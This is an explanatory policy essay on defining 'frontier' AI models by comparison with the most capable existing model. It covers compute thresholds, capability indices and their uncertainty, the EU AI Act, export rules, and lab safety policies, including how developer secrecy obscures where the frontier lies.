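# Identifying the Most Capable AI Model When Developers Keep Secrets and Have Reasons to Mislead

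## How a rule can depend on the most capable model

Some rules for artificial intelligence apply only to models that match or nearly match the most capable one in existence. Others exempt any model that is no better than what people can already get. Both are called frontier-relative rules because whether they apply depends on the current most capable model, not on a fixed number. To apply one, a regulator, or a company bound by its own policy, has to know which model leads and by how much. This is hard because companies and states keep their best systems secret and can sometimes gain by misreporting them.

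A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer trains the model by automatically tuning these numbers on text and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, for comparing models. Developers release a model when they let outsiders use it, often as an online service. If they publish the weights for anyone to download, it is an open-weight model. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time, so membership changes whenever a better model arrives.

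### Why fixed thresholds go out of date

Lawmakers mostly began with a threshold for training compute. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order set it at 10²⁶ FLOP, several American states have since adopted the same figure, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is useful here because a developer can estimate it before a training run starts, and so knows early whether the rule will apply, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards.

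A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. No model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP when the executive order came out. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many would follow. They projected the total computing power available for AI, assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training released models, divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation a thousand times. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (median 81), with each year adding more than the year before. The medians are probably low, since the database behind them lists only notable models.

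A fixed compute threshold also misses capable models that fall below it. Better algorithms get the same ability out of less compute. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, passes on much of the stronger model's ability with relatively little compute. A developer can also spend extra compute when the model answers instead of when it is trained. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used ten thousand times the usual compute to answer. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

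A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, meant to single out the leading models, has missed some of them. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a disclosure made on 4 December 2026 by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the company's very largest models may well have used more.

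Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, that would roughly double the number of models above it by the end of 2028. It is getting harder for a fixed compute threshold to include the leading models while covering only a small group.

### The parts of a frontier-relative rule

The obvious fix is a threshold that moves with the leading models. Kumar and Manning describe a simple version, which they call a frontier-connected threshold. A regulator looks up the largest training run to date and, for the next three months, puts extra reporting duties on any new model whose training run is at least a tenth that size. They forecast that the number of models covered would stay flat, at a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90 percent range is wide (6 to 35).

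Every rule of this type has the same parts:

- the reference set *C*, the models that count when someone works out where the frontier is;
- the measure *m*, which gives each model a number;
- the frontier *F*, the highest value of *m* in *C*;
- the margin *d*, how far below the frontier a model may be and still fall under the rule;
- the date on which someone reads *F*.

The rule covers a model *x* if *m*(*x*) ≥ *F* − *d*. In Kumar and Manning's version, *C* is every model trained so far, *m* is the base-ten logarithm of training compute, *d* is 1, and the regulator reads *F* at the start of each three-month period.

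The meaning of *F* depends on which models the reference set *C* includes. *F* is the capability frontier if *C* includes every model in existence, and the public frontier if it includes only models that outsiders can use or test. The gap between the two frontiers is the capability that developers are holding back.

A rule about capability needs a measure of what models can do, not just of the compute used to train them. One candidate is the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 on this index in December 2024, and o3 scored about 147 in April 2025. Epoch AI found that the top score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared.

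Drafters can also state the margin as a length of time. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Here *C* contains only those older models, and *d* is zero because the delay already provides the margin. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test, under which a model or system may trail the best by at most 12 months across a wide range of general benchmarks.

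If the frontier rises by *g* points a year, a lag of *L* years equals a margin of *g* × *L* points. At 14 points a year, a 12-month lag is a 14-point margin, and an 8-point margin is a lag of about seven months. These equivalences change with the speed of progress. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the 12-month rule covers models up to 28 points below the frontier, while the 8-point rule covers only about the last three and a half months of progress. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the reverse problem with their definition, which would cover very few systems if scores rose more slowly.

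### Four kinds of rule

The simplest kind of rule requires measures such as testing, reporting or outside audits for models near the frontier. The formula above determines when it applies. Brundage and colleagues in effect use two margins, recommending a basic audit for frontier AI in general and a deeper one for the companies closest to the state of the art.

A rule can also exempt a model from some duty if *m*(*x*) ≤ *P*, where *P* is the best score among models already available. The rationale is that restricting a model protects nobody if anyone can already download one that is as good. This reasoning depends heavily on what "available" means, because a company can monitor or shut off an online service but cannot recall a downloaded file.

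A third possibility is to limit how far anyone may go beyond the frontier. The rule then forbids *m*(*x*) > *F* + *s*, where *s* is the permitted step, so that safety work has time to catch up between steps. In the closest current proposal, made on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on evolving limits to how capable AI may become, with proof of safeguards before each limit is passed. Their limits are relative to people, not to the leading model, but it would be hard to pick a sensible first limit without knowing how capable the best existing models are, since some company's unreleased model might already be over it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman named neither a first limit nor anyone to check compliance. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity,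 which comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this number leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

The last kind of rule asks developers to match the best safety practice among the leaders, so it compares their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies partly against "industry best practices", and to include how a company handles models it uses only internally. Capability still matters, because someone must first decide who the leaders are. Someone must then find out what the most careful of them does, and companies do not always publish that either.

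### Four developers and a margin of eight

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, have best models that score 160, 155, 150 and 145 on a capability index. (Developer C is unrelated to the set *C*.) The scores are invented, but the five-point gaps are realistic, since each is a little larger than the gap between o1 and o3. Everyone reports honestly, all four models count, and the margin is 8.

The frontier is 160, so the threshold is 152. The rule covers developers A and B. It does not cover C, which is two points below the threshold, or D, which is seven points below.

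Small changes to the rule can affect which developers it covers. With a margin of 10, it covers developer C. It also covers C if A's model drops out of the reference set, because the line then falls to 147, even though C's model hasn't changed. If A instead releases a successor at 168, the line rises to 160, and B no longer has the duty despite having the same model as before.

If the rule also exempts any model no better than the best open-weight model from another developer, and B's is the only open-weight model of the four, then *P* is 155.

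| Developer | Score | Duty near the frontier (line at 152) | Exemption (*P* = 155) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | covered | not exempt |
| B | 155 | covered | not exempt |
| C | 150 | not covered | exempt |
| D | 145 | not covered | exempt |

Without the words "from another developer", B could win an exemption by publishing its own weights, because its model would then be compared with itself. The choice of reference set matters just as much. If the exemption also counted online services, and A sold access to its model, *P* would be 160 and B would be exempt too.

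### Arguments for and against a moving line

The main argument for such a rule is that it keeps covering only a few models without amendments to the law. A regulator can plan for fifteen models a year more easily than for an unknown number between 103 and 306. Maldonado adds that a rule meant for exceptional models no longer serves its purpose when it covers a large and growing number of ordinary ones, whose developers must then pay for audits and reports about catastrophes they could not cause.

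The most serious objection is that a model's danger may not depend on how it compares with other models. At Epoch AI's pace, Developer C's model, at 150, would have led the field about nine months earlier, and a frontier-relative rule would have covered it then. It has lost none of its abilities since. Defences may have improved, but the formula doesn't account for this. Kumar and Manning concede that the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to others. A general index can also miss a specialised model that scores poorly overall but is dangerous in one field. Brundage and colleagues suggest using several thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under the rule. This seems the best available answer to both problems.

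A threshold that moves with the most capable model also makes a developer's duties harder to predict. The developer can count its own FLOP in advance, but its duties would depend on what its rivals have built. One compromise is a fixed threshold that an agency revises. Some worry that agencies will stretch their powers or lack the expertise to do this. The Institute for Law and AI, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), responds by proposing scheduled reviews and set procedures for updates. Transformer, in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, defends keeping compute central, arguing that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions on a secret training run and then lie to the government about it. That argument weakens as leading models come out of smaller runs, but a large run still leaves evidence, such as chips and electricity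 bills, that doesn't depend on anyone testing the model and reporting its score.

### Three facts that secrecy removes

Anyone applying these formulas needs to know which models exist, how good they are and when their developers finished them. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

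A developer can keep a model secret for months. The internal Anthropic charts that Kaplan published on 4 December 2026 included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that the latest scored well above the best model the company had released. Until then, a regulator working from public information would have underestimated Anthropic's best model.

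Quality is difficult to establish even for outsiders who are given access to a developer. The independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

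Completion dates get the least attention. The Frontier Model Forum's 12-month period starts at wide deployment, which anyone can observe. A rule that counts unreleased models has to start its period at the end of training, a date the developer knows but outsiders may not. If A finishes its model in August and first mentions it in November, every reading of *F* in between is five points too low.

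## Laws, agreements and company policies that refer to the most advanced models

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act is the main law in force that defines a regulated model by comparing it with the best ones. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. It poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

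In the formula above, the margin *d* is zero. The definition does not specify the measure *m*, the date for reading *F* or how many models count as "the most advanced". Among the four developers whose models score 160, 155, 150 and 145, the definition covers only developer A if just the top model counts. If the top three count, a model needs to score only 150, the lowest score among them.

The word "recorded" limits the comparison to abilities that someone has observed and written down. If A has trained its model but nobody has tested it, the model has no recorded capabilities, and B's 155 becomes the top score. The Act doesn't specify whose records count. Internal test logs are records in the ordinary sense, so on a broad reading a secret model would count once its developer had tested it. But Article 3 also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put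 on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adds that the whole Act doesn't apply to them. In practice the comparison is mostly among released models, so *F* is close to the public frontier.

For most large models nobody has to settle these questions, because under Article 51 of the EU AI Act a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. According to EY (2025), the provider can submit arguments with the notification that the model, despite its high capabilities, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough. This defence is an odd fit for a comparative definition, because a provider whose model has fallen behind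 the leaders would want to dispute the capabilities themselves, and it isn't obvious that having fallen behind is a "specific characteristic".

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in the definition. *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission has to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute (or the cost, time or energy of training), the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of business and individual users. Of these, benchmark results are the most direct evidence of how a model compares with the leaders. A model with ordinary scores and a very large number of users could qualify on impact alone.

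The Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks without a new act of parliament. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests measuring the capabilities directly. The study is part of a *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* from the Commission's research service. It uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, to reduce results on a varied set of existing benchmarks to a few underlying numbers, and uses those to identify models with high-impact capabilities. The proposal is not official policy, and it would work only for models that someone has tested on those benchmarks.

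### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

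The Seoul definition has nearly the same wording as the AI Act's, but with "present" instead of "recorded". A model's abilities are present in it even if nobody has tested or announced the model. Read literally, the Seoul definition therefore refers to the capability frontier. No signatory can know where that frontier is, because each sees only its own unreleased models.

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments used an earlier version of the phrase, "today's most advanced models", which could mean the best models of that month or the best on whatever day someone reads the declaration. The Seoul text drops "today's", so its definition more clearly changes as better models appear. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and each company applies the definition to itself.

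### The export rule tied to open-weight models

The United States briefly had a rule with a much more definite reference set. In 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, had recommended audits of certain closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. It was most concerned about closed models more capable than the best models with widely available weights.

The department used a similar comparison in January 2025, when it issued the first American export controls on AI models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models to any country. Officials would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and eighteen partners. The control started at 10²⁶ operations, but a note exempted some models above that line, in four steps:

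1. Find the most advanced model that anyone has published. For weights, "published" in effect means open-weight, so a model that people can only use online doesn't count.
2. Score it on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.
3. Work out how many operations it would take to train a model that scores as well.
4. Exempt every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

The threshold was therefore the larger of 10²⁶ and the number from step 3. If matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. If it took only 4 × 10²⁵, the threshold stayed at 10²⁶. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this as letting the scale "float upwards" as developers publish better models.

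The reference set was the best part of the design. Open-weight models are public, so a regulator could find and test every model that counted, and no secret model could affect the threshold. The rule also left developers free to publish their weights, and the note did not distinguish between American and foreign developers, so a foreign developer could have loosened the control on American companies by publishing a strong enough model. An American company could also have loosened the control on its best closed model by publishing another model that was nearly as good.

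Step 3 was the weak point, because there is no single number of operations "needed" to reach a given score. An efficient developer might need a third as many as an average one. The exemption also depended on the capability of the open-weight model but only on the compute of the closed one, so an efficient developer could have built a closed model better than every open-weight model and still qualified for it. The measure of capability was unsettled too, since the note referred to an "aggregate" of benchmarks and the section on classification requests referred to an "average".

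ArentFox Schiff explains that exporters made the initial classification of their own models, using official guidance or technical opinions from two government bodies, or could ask the department for a ruling. Under a separate limit, models built on open weights stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the number used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

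Nobody had to carry out the four steps. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the official in charge of export controls told staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the department also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule.

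### A threshold that the public can't read

A newer American definition is classified. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The agencies had until 1 August to create a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) expected the definition to come from the classified process, although developers can discuss with the government whether a particular model is covered.

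Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House did not plan to publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported one leaked detail, that the framework leaves out open-weight models. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is a fixed score or moves with the leading models.

| Text | Models used for comparison | Measure | Date of the comparison | Who decides |
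|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the most advanced models with recorded capabilities | not fixed; training above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption | not stated | the European Commission, usually after the provider notifies it |
| Seoul commitments | the most advanced models, released or not | not stated | not stated | each company |
| AI Diffusion Rule (withdrawn) | the most advanced published model | benchmarks, converted into training compute | not stated; in effect, when the company exports | the exporter, or the Commerce Department on request |
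| June 2026 order | classified, if there are any | classified tests of cyber capabilities | classified | national security agencies |

### Anthropic's commitments about its rivals

Some companies let their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic's policy is the most detailed on this, but it used to be simpler. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

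Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on leading models.

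Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has three commitments that depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
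- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could copy at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay anything.

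A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models cross it if they become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before, as long as automation is plausibly the main cause and further acceleration is likely. This threshold is also relative, but to Anthropic's own past, because the company judges the doubling against the rate it would expect without much help from AI and against the fastest rate it has sustained without such help.

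Anthropic now considers the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

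METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold. The private version of Anthropic's report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of the required doubling. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

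The first condition for the commitment to delay may therefore hold already. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give dates, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic is "about to build" one. The other condition depends on rivals. Suppose Anthropic were developer A, at 160, and knew that B was at 155. At 14 points a year, B would catch up in about four months, and Anthropic alone would decide whether that counts as "soon". Secrecy among rivals also weakens the commitment. If B published nothing, the commitment would not apply even if B were a year behind, because A would have no clear evidence of the gap.

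The second commitment has the same weakness, since one secretive competitor is enough to prevent strong evidence about all competitors. Anthropic admits that it often "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgment.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the policy as a commitment to safety only when Anthropic is in the lead, and objects that it has no check between finishing a model and releasing it. That is a little too strong, because the company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and it still has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. But a commitment to consider pausing is much weaker than the promise it replaced.

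Comparisons with rivals also matter when Anthropic is not ahead. The company may conclude that AI systems like its own create a high level of risk across the industry, but justify going forward partly because its models add little to the danger others' models already pose. It must then publish what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it.

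### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

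The clause covers development as well as release, so a secret model could trigger it, but OpenAI would still have to confirm that the model existed and lacked safeguards. If OpenAI is unsure about a rival, its own safeguards stay in place, whereas Anthropic's first commitment no longer requires Anthropic to delay when it is unsure. OpenAI's version is therefore safer if rivals keep secrets, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has confirmed enough.

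Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. The February 2025 version says that some safeguards do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It doesn't set a standard of evidence or specify how many rivals would have to decline to adopt safeguards before Google DeepMind could do the same.

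### Whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier

A dispute about an Anthropic product launch shows how much can depend on the reference set. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it said it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. Some people took this restraint for a standing policy. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

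In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and published benchmark scores above those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise not to meaningfully advance the capabilities of the best models. Others replied that the company had never published such a promise, and that a modest improvement on a year-old model was not a meaningful advance.

The critics had a good case if Claude is judged against the public frontier. Anthropic's own table ranked its model first, and many people could now buy a better model than before. But the table compared Claude only with models that were already on sale and had published results. It left out Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had announced but not yet fully released, and a footnote acknowledged that others had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4. Anthropic quite possibly did not advance the capability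 frontier, since OpenAI had finished training the original GPT-4 in 2022 and had had plenty of time to build something stronger. Nobody had agreed on a reference set, or on how large a step would be "meaningful", so neither side could prove its point.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He proposes legislation to control the pace of the whole industry, which would not depend on one company's promise about its own launches.

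### Laws that fix a number

American states have mostly used fixed thresholds rather than comparisons between models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, whether or not it has been released. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to the Californian law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois SB 315 and a draft federal definition also use fixed thresholds.

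A developer can apply such a definition using only its own training records and accounts. But the compute threshold does not change as training becomes more efficient. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than the threshold, according to the disclosure by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

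An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, tried to combine a fixed threshold for training operations with a measure of capability. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the bill also covered a model trained with fewer operations if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well, on commonly used benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations "in 2024". The aim was to keep the bill from going out of date as training became more efficient.

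Tying performance to 2024 produced a fixed bar for capability, which, like any fixed threshold, would cover more models every year. A bar of 143, the index score of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, would cover all four developers in the earlier example, while the frontier-relative rule with a margin of 8 covers only A and B.

The 2024 standard was also hard to apply because no model on the market passed 10²⁶ operations until 2025. Anyone using it would have had to estimate the performance of a model that nobody had released, or find out whether some company had built one in secret.

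Legislators removed the capability test, which would have covered strong models trained with little compute, after critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation. To be covered by the final version, a model had to take more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The cost requirement would have exempted models that took a lot of compute but had become cheap to train. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but changing the $100 million figure would have required a new statute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

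## Putting different models on one capability scale

The EU AI Act and the Seoul commitments require a comparison between models but don't specify how to make it. Regulators and companies have four main candidates for the measure *m*: a score that combines many benchmarks, the length of the tasks a model can finish, the compute used to train it, and how well it predicts text. The ranking of the models often depends on the measure chosen.

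### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark separates models only briefly, because weak models all score near zero and strong enough models all score near the top. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, and two models may have no test in common.

Epoch AI's index gets around this with item response theory, a technique that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every model gets an ability *a*, and every benchmark gets a difficulty *b* and a steepness *k*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

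score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*a* − *b*)))

where exp(*z*) means *e* to the power *z*. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. As ability rises the score approaches 100 percent, faster if *k* is large.

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer estimates them by adjusting them all together until the formula's predictions come as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, even after they dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

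The empty cells do little harm as long as some models' scores link the benchmarks. For example, suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 2, a hard one has unknown difficulty, and both have a steepness of 4. Model X takes only the easy one and scores 73 percent, which puts its ability at 2.25. Model Y takes only the hard one and scores 27 percent. Model Z takes both, scoring 88 percent on the easy one, which puts its ability at 2.5, and 50 percent on the hard one, so the hard one's difficulty must also be 2.5. Y's ability is therefore 2.25, the same as X's, although X and Y never took the same test.

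The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI's published index rescales these scores to 130 and 150, which makes one unit about 24 points. Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of progress, 0.55 units a year, is therefore about 13 points a year, close to the 14 in Epoch AI's more recent estimate. But equal distances on the scale are partly a product of the formula, so an eight-point margin near 160 may be a bigger or smaller practical difference than one near 130.

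### Leaders too close to separate

Epoch AI publishes a 90 percent interval with each score, based on fitting the index 500 times to randomly redrawn versions of the data. These were the top four models in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Score | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
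| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but each score's interval is about six points wide. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the chance that Fable 5 was really ahead would be about 61 percent. The errors probably aren't independent, because the two models were scored on many of the same benchmarks, so a careful regulator would count how often each model leads across the 500 fits. Either way, the table doesn't show which of the four models was best.

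The uncertainty also affects models well below the top. With a margin of 8, the September data would put the line at 154.48. The rule would then cover Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 154.61, but not the July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 154.35. Their scores differ by about a quarter of a point, while their intervals are about four points wide. If GPT-5.5 Pro was the true leader and its score was right, the line would drop to 153.71 and the rule would cover both models.

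Scores also change after publication. An earlier edition of the index, which Epoch AI published after both models were out, had Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. In the September edition, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, at 153.3 to 153.1. Any rule that relies on the index has to specify the edition as well as the date.

The leaders' scores are also less certain than those of many models a little below them. The interval for OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, is less than three points wide, about half the width of those for the September leaders. The leaders' scores depend on the newest and hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that the difficulty of these benchmarks is hard to estimate because few models do well on them.

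The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which its inventors admit is false. They found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for some fields, and these can have different leaders. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the top overall score, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but that Fable 5.1 leads the software index, 167 to 164. A regulator worried about hacking could reasonably prefer the software index, and would then identify Fable 5.1 as the frontier model.

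### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic computes its own variant, the AECI, which combines public benchmarks with the company's internal ones, according to the technical summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The company can use the AECI to score a model long before release. Outsiders can't recompute the scores because they don't have the internal tests.

The two scales are not interchangeable. Anthropic's figure for o1 is 142.5 and Epoch AI's is 142.7, but for o3 Anthropic has 149 and Epoch AI has 147.1. The step from o1 to o3 is therefore 6.5 points on Anthropic's scale and 4.4 on Epoch AI's. A margin written for Epoch AI's index would represent a different capability gap on Anthropic's.

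In a study of how fast Anthropic was progressing, METR published a chart of scores for the company's models, some of them unreleased. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user, redraws the chart and cites a trend of 29 points a year, about twice the pace that Epoch AI finds for the industry's public models. The trend depends on which models are included. METR had argued against reading the chart as only a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest model line. dprkay got a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. With so few data points, both accounts are hard to rule out, and a rule that converts a time lag into a margin in points would give different results under each.

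### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon is easier to picture than an index score. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then tries the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the value of *t* at which the model has an even chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model needs. The curve has the same shape as the one behind Epoch AI's index, but it uses task length as the measure of difficulty.

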